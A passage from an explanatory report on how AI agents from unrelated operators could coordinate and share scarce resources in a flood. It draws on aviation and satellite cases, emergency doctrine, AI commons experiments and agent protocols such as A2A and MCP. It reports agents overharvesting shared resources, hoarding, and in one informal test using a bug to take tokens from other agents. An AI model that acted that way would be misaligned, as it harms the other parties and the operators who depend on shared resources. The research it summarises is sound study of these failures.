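GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared, and a different way of organising the agents has since done better. In *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026) extended the simulation to 25 missions with up to 50 agents and tried eight models. They arranged the agents under two types of manager. One divides work that can proceed in parallel, such as searching different areas. The other puts dependent steps in order, so that helicopters leave only once a scout has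 found the fire. Hierarchies designed by people raised the final score by 64% on average compared with the four earlier systems, and those designed by language models raised it by 44%. Larger models did not always do better.

All these agents share a designer and a goal. Ji and colleagues also draw up the hierarchy before the mission begins, using a complete list of the agents and what each can do. The four agents in the flood have no such list, and nobody has the authority to put the hospital's agent in charge of the courier's. The results support having a clear structure, but they don't show how unrelated operators could agree on one. *Encouraging emergent coordination in collective autonomous air mobility systems (CAAMS)*, from the University of Illinois, describes work on measuring what happens in drone firefighting when agents have their own objectives, but it gives no results yet.

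### Aircraft and satellites

The collision-avoidance units on airliners already divide one small job, deciding which aircraft climbs and which descends. Each unit tracks the other aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers automatically with its altitude. If a collision could be less than about half a minute away, the unit selects a direction, alerts its own pilots and sends the other unit a message that rules out the same direction.

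The country of registration assigns each aircraft a unique address. If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher address reverses its choice. This works because the address is fixed, both units have it, and every manufacturer follows the same rule, even though the address has nothing to do with which aircraft could climb more easily.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The planes' collision-avoidance units had worked, signaling the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. But seconds earlier, an air traffic controller who didn't know what instructions the units would give had told the Russian crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their unit, so both planes descended.

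Either authority alone would probably have separated them. The guidance at the time did not make clear enough which one took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the unit even when a controller contradicts it, and the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. In the flood, a drone could similarly receive conflicting orders from the courier's office and the agent that awarded it a job, so the courier needs to decide in advance which takes priority.

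Satellite operators have had less guidance on who should act. In late August 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) and SpaceX discussed a possible collision between ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus and one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The risk was then about 1 in 50,000, and they agreed that neither needed to move. New tracking data later raised the risk to more than 1 in 1,000, well above the 1 in 10,000 at which operators commonly act. According to SpaceX, a fault in its paging system kept its on-call operator from seeing the later messages. ESA acted alone and moved Aeolus on 2 September.

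No rule determined who should move. If both operators had moved without telling each other, they might have steered back into each other's path, like the two delivery robots in the corridor.

There is still no binding worldwide rule on which satellite should move to avoid a collision, but some operators have agreed on their own rules. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, which normally hold their course. Starlink satellites plan avoidance manoeuvres automatically, and SpaceX reported more than 144,000 of them in the six months to May 2025. Where no agreement exists, operators exchange data and negotiate case by case. A NASA official said in 2025 that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a close approach for the first time, offering to move its own satellite if NASA's stayed put.

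In December 2025, however, SpaceX complained that a satellite from a new Chinese launch had passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite, and that the launching side had not shared its data beforehand.

### How emergency services share command

Police, fire and ambulance services regularly work at the same scene despite having different chains of command and priorities. Britain has a joint doctrine for this, and the College of Policing's *Multi-agency emergency response planning* lists its five principles. Each principle has a rough counterpart for the agents in the flood.

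| Principle | What commanders should do | Possible counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Co-locate | Meet at one safe, easily identified place | Listen on one agreed channel |
| Communicate | Use clear language without jargon | Define units, places and times in the first message |
| Co-ordinate | Agree on a lead organisation, priorities and resources | Agree on who announces jobs |
| Jointly understand risk | Share information about threats and agree on precautions | Report hazards such as wind, live cables and rising water |
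| Shared situational awareness | Use a standard report and a common decision model | Send observations in a fixed format |

The standard report, called METHANE, covers whether the incident is major, its exact location and type, the hazards, the access routes, the number of casualties and the emergency services needed. An agent could fill in such a form easily, and the recipient would know what to expect in each field.

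Responders can have a doctrine and still fail to follow it under pressure. Britain already had these principles when a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena in May 2017. The fire service's liaison officer could not get through to the police duty officer, who was overwhelmed with calls, and sent crews to a fire station about three miles away. The first fire engines reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion.

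CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes a milder version of this in an exercise where 30 senior commanders from 11 agencies responded to a simulated firearms attack on a shopping centre. Researchers recorded who spoke to whom during the attack, 48 hours later and three weeks later. At first most information went through the police, who were so occupied with the overall strategy that they missed important information from other agencies. Decisions were late and uncertain. As communication became less centralised, the agencies made more decisions jointly and had fewer conflicts.

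Decentralising may not have caused all of that improvement, since the commanders were also under less pressure once the attack was over. But the early trouble fits what happened in Manchester and suggests a risk for the contract net. A supply agent that announces every job, compares every bid and also runs the hospital's store could miss a message that a road has flooded.

CREST recommends "boundary spanners", people who pass information between agencies so that the lead organisation doesn't have to. In the flood, the operators could give this task to the building agent, which has a large battery and a high roof for an antenna. It would relay bids and reports and repeat any that went unanswered, while the supply agent would still decide who carries the oxygen.

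## Sharing what is scarce

Even after the couriers' agents have divided the jobs, all their drones still recharge on the tower roof. Suppose the tower's battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) beyond what the pumps need before morning. Each of the twelve drones needs 0.5 kWh for its next trip and can hold 1 kWh. If each takes only 0.5 kWh, the drones use 6 kWh and the pumps run all night. If each fills up in case there is no power later, they use 12 kWh and the pumps stop.

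Charging fully is a sensible precaution for any one drone. It becomes more sensible when other drones do it too, because a drone that expects the power to run out should charge before the others do. Most of what the agents share in an emergency is vulnerable to the same kind of rush.

| Shared resource | One agent's reasonable precaution | Result if every agent does it |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth on the last working masts | Send each message several times | New messages can't get through |
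| Computing capacity | Run a backup copy, or reason for longer before acting | Every agent slows down |
| Charging points | Fill the battery completely | Later arrivals find no power |
| Road space | Stop and wait when unsure | Waiting vehicles block ambulances |
| Attention of human staff | Ask a person to confirm | Nobody gets an answer in time |

Agents may not know in advance that a resource will run short. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies agents from different developers that compete for resources such as charging slots and bandwidth. At each step, an agent decides whether to try to use the resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others want it.

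Unrelated programs have already exhausted shared resources by accident. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers, programs that download web pages as training data for AI models. Competing crawlers sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down.

Private reserves are also an inefficient way to prepare for bad luck. Suppose each of the four agents has a 10% chance of needing an extra kWh during the night. If each sets one aside, they hold back 4 kWh in total. A shared reserve of 2 kWh would be enough 99.6% of the time, since it fails only if three or more agents need it. This assumes that their needs are independent, but a sudden rise in the river could make all four agents need extra energy at once.

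### A lake with 100 tons of fish

Researchers usually study this problem with a fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they fish, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can keep fishing at this rate forever. The table shows the stock at the start of each month under this rule and two others.

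| Month | Everyone takes 10 | Everyone takes 12 | One agent takes 14 in the first month; otherwise everyone takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 92 |
| 3 | 100 | 40, all caught | 84 |
| 4 | 100 | – | 68 |
| 5 | 100 | – | 36, all caught |

Agents that take 12 tons a month get 32 tons each before the fish run out, while those that take 10 get 120 each over a year. The last column shows that one mistake can empty the lake if nobody reacts to it. The safe catch is half the current stock, so 10 tons each is safe only when the lake is full. After the first month's excess, the agents would have to take 8.4 tons each to refill the lake by the following month.

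Whether an agent gains from overfishing depends on how long it expects to stay. An agent that takes 2 extra tons in one month reduces the next month's stock by 4. If everyone then takes an equal share of the new safe catch, each gets 9.6 tons a month instead of 10. The greedy agent has gained 2 tons and loses 0.4 a month, so it comes out behind only after five months. In the flood, the agents share a battery for only one night, so a delayed loss like this would do little to deter them from taking extra.

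### What GovSim found in 2024

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation built around this fishery. Five copies of one model chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. The simulation lasted up to 12 months and ended early if the stock fell below 5 tons. Two other versions used the same arithmetic, with sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river. The paper reports testing fifteen models but lists sixteen.

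Each model had 15 runs across the three versions. GPT-4o's groups kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 runs (53%), Claude 3 Opus's in 7, GPT-4-turbo's in 6, Qwen-110B's in 3 and GPT-4's in 1. The other eight models in the main results never did. Several of them collected an average of 20 tons per agent, which means they took all 100 tons in the first month.

Communication helped the agents conserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four most successful models, the agents overused the resource by 22%. In most discussions, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the safe catch. When the researchers asked models separately how much they would take, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. The discussions may therefore have improved the agents' judgement as well as their restraint.

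The researchers also tried a form of the moral question "what if everyone did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence told the agents how much they could safely take, as well as prompting them to consider everyone's behaviour, so the number alone may explain the improvement. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same wording. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give one group only the number and another only the question.

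Agreements were vulnerable to outsiders. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. Full survival fell from 53% to 33%. In one run, though, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it. A courier's agent that arrives halfway through the flood would also be unaware of any limits the others had agreed on.

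### Newer models under scarcity

The models in GovSim are now old, but newer ones still exhaust shared resources in some conditions. *Theory of Scene* repeated the three versions with a 2026 Qwen model and no discussion between agents. Agents that chose the most useful action sustained the resource for an average of 27% of the 12 rounds. Three prompting methods that had agents predict one another averaged 16%, 32% and 47%. According to *Theory of Scene*, predicting others backfires because an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. But two of the three methods did better than making no prediction, so that can't be the whole explanation.

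*Theory of Scene* proposes that each agent recognise that the resource is limited and take its own share, a method that raised survival to 85% of the rounds. Without the part of the prompt about whether shares were already assigned, survival fell to 58%, and agents tended to divide the whole stock instead of the safe catch, which fails to protect the resource even when the shares are equal.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the tower's battery. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity user that also produced some power. Together they needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve, which started with 30 kWh and could hold 60. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and more slowly as it emptied. The agents could not communicate and were told to keep their own operations going.

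The researchers varied how fast the reserve could refill. When it could regain at least 11 kWh per round, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved it almost perfectly. When it could regain at most 9.17 kWh, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The shortage was initially less than half a kWh per agent, about 5% of an agent's nightly use. More than 90% of the resulting reliance on outside power came in the second half of the runs, so the agents made their own service worse later on.

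Self-interest alone does not explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if each valued service one round later at 95% as much as service now. At 90%, they would drain it much as the models did. The models were not necessarily impatient, since failing to understand how the reserve replenished itself could produce the same result. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok.

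Agents might do better if they could make binding rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in the GovSim fishery write laws as short programs and vote on them. The simulation carried out any law that won a majority. Each agent needed 7 fish per round, and any agent that could not cover this from its catch or savings was permanently eliminated. Rehm tested eight models and counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving.

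| Size of the lake | Sustainable catch | Total need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, although the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. They helped little in the smallest lake, which could feed exactly four of the five agents. Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely voted for it. When Rehm replayed one such law, it passed in 8% of votes if the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and in 55% if the removal came later.

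Starting the smallest-lake game with 100 fish in a shared treasury raised success to 11 of 40 runs, and ten of those kept all five members. Extended reasoning also produced 11 successes, but all of them involved removing a member. The treasury result is more useful for the flood because operators can stock a reserve beforehand. During the night, the agents may be unable to agree on whose drones go uncharged, and they would have no simulation to enforce their laws.

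### Larger groups

Willis and colleagues studied resource sharing among many more agents. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in plain language and then turn them into code. Half of the instructions asked for strategies that served the group, and half for strategies that served the player. The researchers collected 9,216 strategies and ran them in groups of 4 to 256 for 20 rounds. The agents could not communicate or identify one another.

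One of the three games was a public goods game, in which players contributed to a pot that the game doubled and shared equally. Another was a version of the collective-risk game, in which players prevent a disaster only if enough of them contribute. The third was a common-pool game, in which each player chose between a restrained harvest and one twice as large. The stock recovered fully if everyone chose the restrained harvest, but ran out in one round if everyone chose the larger one.

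The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of anyone earning more. The table shows the total payoff after about 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 | Users with group-serving instructions, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
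| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

The rules of the common-pool game suggest why group size matters. A player that takes the larger harvest doubles its own income in any group. With three restrained partners, this reduces the next round's stock by 16%, so the player's own income soon suffers, but with 63 the reduction is less than 1%. Even in groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's group-serving strategies, the payoff was only about 50%.

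Willis and colleagues describe these results as a guide to risks, not a forecast. Users in the simulation freely copied whatever had succeeded, and no agent could change its strategy after the game began. A flood is too short for such copying, but earlier copying could determine which agents are running when the flood arrives.

Agents that can talk don't necessarily share better. In an informal test described in *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a shared pool of extra tokens and limited budgets of their own, and told them to live as long as possible. Tokens are the pieces of text a model produces. In one session, an agent raced to claim the pool, but the group later began leaving notes about working together. In another, agents had to sign their messages in a public file. They emptied the pool, and then a software bug let them take tokens from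 each other. One agent took 1,750 from another. The test had few runs and the sessions differed in several ways, so it does not show what caused the difference.

### When everyone tries again at once

A retry storm is a common form of sudden shared demand on computer networks. Suppose a flood service that can process 100 requests a second comes back after an outage when 1,000 agents are waiting. Each agent sends a request, waits one second, and sends another if it has no answer.

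In the first second, the service answers 100 agents. The other 900 give up on their first requests and send new ones, but the old ones are still in the queue. The service spends the next nine seconds processing them, although no agent is still waiting for the answers. By the time it reaches the second batch, the agents have abandoned that too. The service keeps working at full capacity without answering any agent in time, until the agents send fewer requests.

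The usual solution is for each agent to wait a random time before retrying, and to double the maximum wait after each failure. The following figures assume that all 1,000 agents are still waiting.

| Each agent waits a random time up to | Average requests per second |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 |
| 2 seconds | 500 |
| 4 seconds | 250 |
| 8 seconds | 125 |
| 16 seconds | about 63 |

At 16 seconds, the average load is below the service's capacity of 100, so the queue can clear. The waits must be random and must grow longer. If every agent waited exactly 16 seconds, all 1,000 would return together, and if the random waits never grew longer, the load would stay too high. The rule works even if no agent knows the service's capacity or the number of other agents. The random number should come from ordinary software, because copies of a language model might all choose the same one.

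The early internet shows how unrelated programs come to follow such rules. In October 1986, traffic between two research sites in Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40 as computers kept resending lost data. Van Jacobson and others then changed the standard networking software so that computers sent less when data went missing. Organisations that had never dealt with each other adopted the rule because it came with their operating systems.

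Waiting is also partly in each agent's own interest, because a retry sent while many others are retrying will probably fail, and many services refuse requests from programs that retry too often. But an agent that retries ten times a second may still get in before one that waits, and an operator could easily decide that its own emergency justifies doing so. Random waits also don't reflect need, so a message about oxygen may wait behind a question about a parcel. The service could give priority to messages that report a danger to life, provided that few agents report one falsely.

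Agents can also underuse a service that has recovered. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents left capacity unused even when they had accurate information about it, because they did not spread out across the available resources. Suppose two radio links can each carry five agents, and ten agents choose between them. If each agent chooses at random with equal probability, about 8.8 get through on average. If all ten choose the link that has just come back, only five get through.

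### San Francisco's robotaxis

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent the company's remote staff more requests for confirmation than they could answer promptly. Fortune (2025) reports that the power cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses, and that some driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

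Waymo has not published its staffing figures, so the numbers in this example of such a queue are invented. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and cars send 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes. At 40 requests a minute or fewer, there would be almost no queue.

The waiting cars also took up road space. An analysis by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Answering requests in the order they arrived could mean clearing a car that was still blocked by another.

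Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves, which spread out their use of the road. It also began giving all its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark traffic lights more decisively. This reduces the demand for staff attention.

These measures were possible because one company controlled the whole fleet. If the cars had belonged to five unrelated operators, no operator could have ordered all of them off the road or decided whose would leave first. Each might also have kept its cars running in the hope that the others would withdraw theirs.

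### Ostrom's principles for one night

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had successfully shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations, sometimes centuries. Many economists had assumed that such resources needed private owners or government control. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she identified eight principles that most lasting arrangements followed. A 2010 review of 91 later studies found good support for them, though mostly from communities whose members expected to go on living together.

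| Principle | Could it work among agents that meet for one night? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource and what it includes | Yes, where someone controls access, as at a charging socket; hardly on an open road |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes, if they depend on something measurable, such as the charge left |
| Users have a say in the rules | Only beforehand, through their operators |
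| Users, or people answerable to them, monitor use | Yes, if every agent can read the meter |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Barely, because there may be no second offence |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A fixed tie-breaking rule at night, and people the next day |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Only if operators and regulators have agreed beforehand |
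| Small arrangements fit within larger ones | Partly, but the flood may cut the links between them |

A 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule limited the herd without anyone having to measure the grass, and neighbours could check it by counting cows. The tower could use a similar rule, under which each drone may draw only the charge it needs for its next confirmed job. The building agent can check the job, meter the charge, and switch off the socket when the drone has had its share.

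Switching off the socket serves much the same purpose as penalties do in a village. A herder who cheats has to face the neighbours for years, so even a small fine has some force. Agents that may never meet again don't have that incentive, unless contracts or reputation make the consequences last beyond the flood. A physical limit works on the first night. It also gives drones less reason to hoard, because a drone that can rely on getting power for its next trip has less need to fill up now.

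This depends on somebody controlling the resource. The tower's battery has an owner and the hospital's staff have a manager, each of whom can set a limit for everyone. Road space and unlicensed radio channels often have nobody in control during an emergency, so agents using them depend on rules their operators installed beforehand, like the random waits on a network.

Clear boundaries can also exclude the wrong agent. If the socket accepts only drones that registered before the flood, a rescue drone from the next county cannot charge there, however urgent its job. The building's managers could reserve some charge for unregistered drones on rescue work, but the building agent would then have to decide whether to believe a drone that claims to be on a rescue.

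## Protocols and incentives for cooperation between operators

Random waiting times, charging limits and rules about who flies where have to be in place before the river rises. Operators that have never dealt with each other can prepare in two ways. They can adopt a protocol, which sets the format and order of messages and what each party does when it receives one. They can also set up a cooperation mechanism, such as a contract or a reputation system, that makes helping the better choice for each operator. AI companies have agreed on message formats quickly, but a format alone gives a hospital's agent no reason to answer an agent from an operator it doesn't know.

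### What Agent2Agent and MCP do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects one agent to another. In the flood, the supply agent could use MCP to read the hospital's stock records and A2A to ask the drone agent for a flight.

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains how an A2A exchange works. Applied to the flood, it would go like this:

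1. *Discovery.* The hospital publishes an "agent card" for its supply agent at a fixed location on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for messages and the way callers must identify themselves.
2. *Request.* The household assistant reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data.
3. *Task.* The supply agent either replies at once or opens a numbered task. The task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause because the agent needs more information or an authorisation.
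4. *Updates.* The household assistant can ask for the task's status, keep a connection open, or give an address to which the supply agent sends any news.
5. *Result.* The supply agent returns what the task produced, such as a delivery record.

The household assistant never sees the supply agent's model, tools or plans, which suits companies that don't want to show each other how their agents work.

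The pause for authorisation fits the hospital's ban on outside releases, since the supply agent could pause the task and ask the night nurse. If the request had come through a chain of agents, each could pass the question up to the next. Pausing a task doesn't itself authorise anything, and Ghumare adds that an agent must not assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages.

An attacker could copy a trusted agent's A2A card and change only the address to receive its requests. A digital signature on the card exposes the change, but the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. A2A also has no standard registry of agents. Skills are described in free text with tags and examples, so finding an agent that can carry a 4 kg cylinder requires a model's judgement or a list that somebody has prepared.

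Neither A2A nor MCP has rules for mutual aid, and A2A has no standard way to mark a request as urgent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields in A2A's messages, and none is for urgency, priority or a deadline. The household assistant can write "battery ends 04:00" in the text or in a free-form field, but the supply agent isn't required to look for it there. Every A2A operation addresses a single agent, so a sender can't broadcast a call for help to all nearby agents. MCP's 2025 versions included an "emergency" level for log messages, but it means that software has become unusable.

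Operators could add the missing fields themselves, because A2A allows extensions and lets an agent require callers to follow one. Even a short extension might help. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, three rules about requesting and answering greatly improved several models' results.

The flood creates two practical problems for A2A. The first is that agents normally reach each other at secure web addresses, which need a working internet connection. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows custom ways of carrying the same messages, so operators could build one for short radio messages. They could also store each other's cards beforehand. The second problem is that A2A 1.0, which became final on 12 March 2026, changed the message format. Agents treat a request without a version number as version 0.3, and an agent that supports only 1.0 returns an error. The hospital's agent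 could therefore reject a request for help from a family that hasn't updated its assistant since 2025, unless the hospital has kept the older version running.

Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 17 August 2026. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, including direct competitors, and Huawei uses it to let its phone assistant hand tasks to other companies' apps. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has 247 member organisations. Rival companies can evidently agree on a format, though most of these uses involve commercial partners rather than strangers.

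MCP also changed in 2026 with its fifth version, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced on 28 July. The project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes it as the largest revision since launch. Servers no longer have to keep track of a session, so any copy of a server can answer any request. Authorisation now more closely follows OAuth, a standard that lets a service grant a program limited access without sharing a password. Credentials now work only with the authorisation server that issued them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is safer, but it means a credential from the courier's login service won't work on the hospital's systems.

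### A common format for public warnings

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) has the urgency fields that A2A lacks. OASIS, an international standards body, adopted CAP in 2004, and weather services and emergency agencies in many countries now use it. An authority can write one message and send it to phones, broadcasters, sirens and road signs, which once needed separate formats.

A CAP alert identifies the sender and outlines the affected area on a map. One field separates real alerts from exercises and tests. Three others describe the threat:

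- urgency, from "immediate" to "future";
- severity, from "extreme" to "minor";
- certainty, from "observed" to "unlikely".

The sender can give each alert an expiry time and can update or cancel the alert. Because severity and certainty are separate fields, an agent can save its most disruptive responses for severe threats that somebody has observed.

The CAP format works because authorities and broadcasters prepared to use it. In the United States, a county that wants to send alerts through the national system must sign an agreement with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, complete training and get permission to send particular kinds of alert in its area. Its software signs each message with a digital certificate. Since 2012, broadcasters have been required to have equipment that can receive CAP alerts.

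An authorised sender can still be wrong. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. There was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. An agent that receives an official flood warning should therefore check its own sensors before doing anything expensive.

CAP is also one-way. Authorities use it to tell people what is happening and what to do, so the household assistant could not use it to ask for a cylinder. In 2008, OASIS published a companion format, EDXL Resource Messaging, with messages for requesting, offering, committing and returning equipment and staff. OASIS designed it for emergency organisations, but its message types are close to what the four agents need.

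### How competing drone companies share airspace

Drone delivery companies have a stronger reason to exchange information, because their aircraft can collide. Each company plans flights through a service supplier, which may be its own software. The supplier describes a planned flight as blocks of airspace with start and end times. A shared discovery service records which suppliers have flights planned in each area, but not the details of those flights.

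Suppose courier A wants to fly to Mill Lane at 02:30.

1. A's supplier asks the discovery service who else has plans near that route at that time.
2. The service names courier B's supplier.
3. A's supplier asks B's directly for the details and chooses a route that avoids B's flight.
4. A's supplier registers the new flight, giving a version code for every plan it checked. If B has changed its plan in the meantime, A's code is out of date, and the service rejects the registration until A has checked again.

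The version codes prevent either company from claiming airspace on the basis of an old list. This solves a problem with simpler rules for dividing work, which fail when two agents follow the same rule but start from different lists. The companies also reveal little to each other, since B doesn't have to publish all its flights or name its customers. Regulators can give some flights, such as medical ones, priority over others, and the lower-priority flight must then change its plan.

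All this took years to prepare. NASA ran flight trials with companies from 2015 to 2019, and the main technical standard dates from 2021. An open-source project, InterUSS, provides software for the discovery service, along with automated tests of whether suppliers' systems work together. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas using such a system. Since January 2023, suppliers in Europe have needed a certificate to provide these services in airspace that governments have designated for them.

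| Need in the flood | Agent2Agent | Common Alerting Protocol | Drone traffic management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right party | Agent cards, but no standard registry | Broadcast to an area | Shared discovery service |
| Marking urgency | No standard field | Urgency, severity and certainty | Priority levels |
| Limiting a message in time | No standard field | Expiry time | Start and end of each flight |
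| Deciding who may take part | Each operator decides | Government permission | Regulators' approval |
| Requesting help | Possible as an ordinary task | No | No |

Sharing flight plans is mainly coordination, because each company protects its own drones by doing it. The system doesn't require Wing to carry Zipline's parcel. Operators need some reason to accept a loss before they give that kind of help.

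### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

Game theorists have several ways to supply that reason, which are easiest to show in the prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because players can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round, and each round is followed by another with probability *δ*. A player who always cooperates earns 2 points per round, for an average total of 2/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects at once earns 3 points, then 1 in each later round, for an average total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when *δ* is one half or more. With *δ* = 0.8, cooperating earns 10 points on average and defecting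 earns 7.

Reputation works similarly when players change partners. A player that defects today loses because tomorrow's partner can see that it did.

A mediator is a third party to which players can delegate their decisions. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on a player's behalf if only that player does. A player whose partner has delegated gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner hasn't delegated, delegating gives the same result as defecting, so delegating never leaves a player worse off.

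A contract changes the payoffs. If the players agree that a lone defector must give the other player 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then better by one point whatever the other player does.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these four mechanisms on language models. They used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

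- a traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and the lower bidder gains at the other's expense;
- a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the proceeds or keep them;
- a public goods game with three players.

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and tested every combination of six models. In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 0.8 and players saw the previous three rounds. In the games with mediators or contracts, each model proposed one, all the players voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

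The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population of users who gradually switched to whichever models earned more.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 32% | – |
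| Reputation, also showing its past partners' records | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, only the old GPT-4o cooperated often. The results in the last column are encouraging compared with the simulations by Willis and colleagues, in which copying successful users nearly destroyed cooperation in large groups. Switching to successful models favours whatever behaviour is rewarded, so it can support cooperation once a mechanism rewards cooperating. But *CoopEval* used groups of only two or three players, and its simulation enforced every contract.

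Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable under all four mechanisms (for reputation, the proof covers the fuller form). They note that universal defection remains stable too. The mechanisms therefore make cooperation possible for self-interested players but do not guarantee it, so the models had to find the better outcome themselves. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was best. Its average payoff under mediation was 24%, compared with about 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

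Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, because other players transferred points to it. Claude averaged 56%, and the researchers describe it as sometimes too nice. A hospital whose agent negotiated like Claude might get the oxygen but overpay heavily for it.

Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and giving the models more information made it less effective still. The models usually defected against partners that had just defected, as the mechanism requires, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

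An earlier experiment suggested that reputation could work for some models. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of twelve identical agents play a donor game, in which one agent can give up points and another receives twice as many. Donors saw how recipients had treated others. After each generation, the half with the most points survived, and new agents started with advice based on the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while groups of GPT-4o did not. Letting agents give up points to punish others helped Claude further, but it didn't help Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Those models are now obsolete, and the agents played only with copies of themselves, whereas most partners in *CoopEval* ran on different models.

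### Programs that read each other

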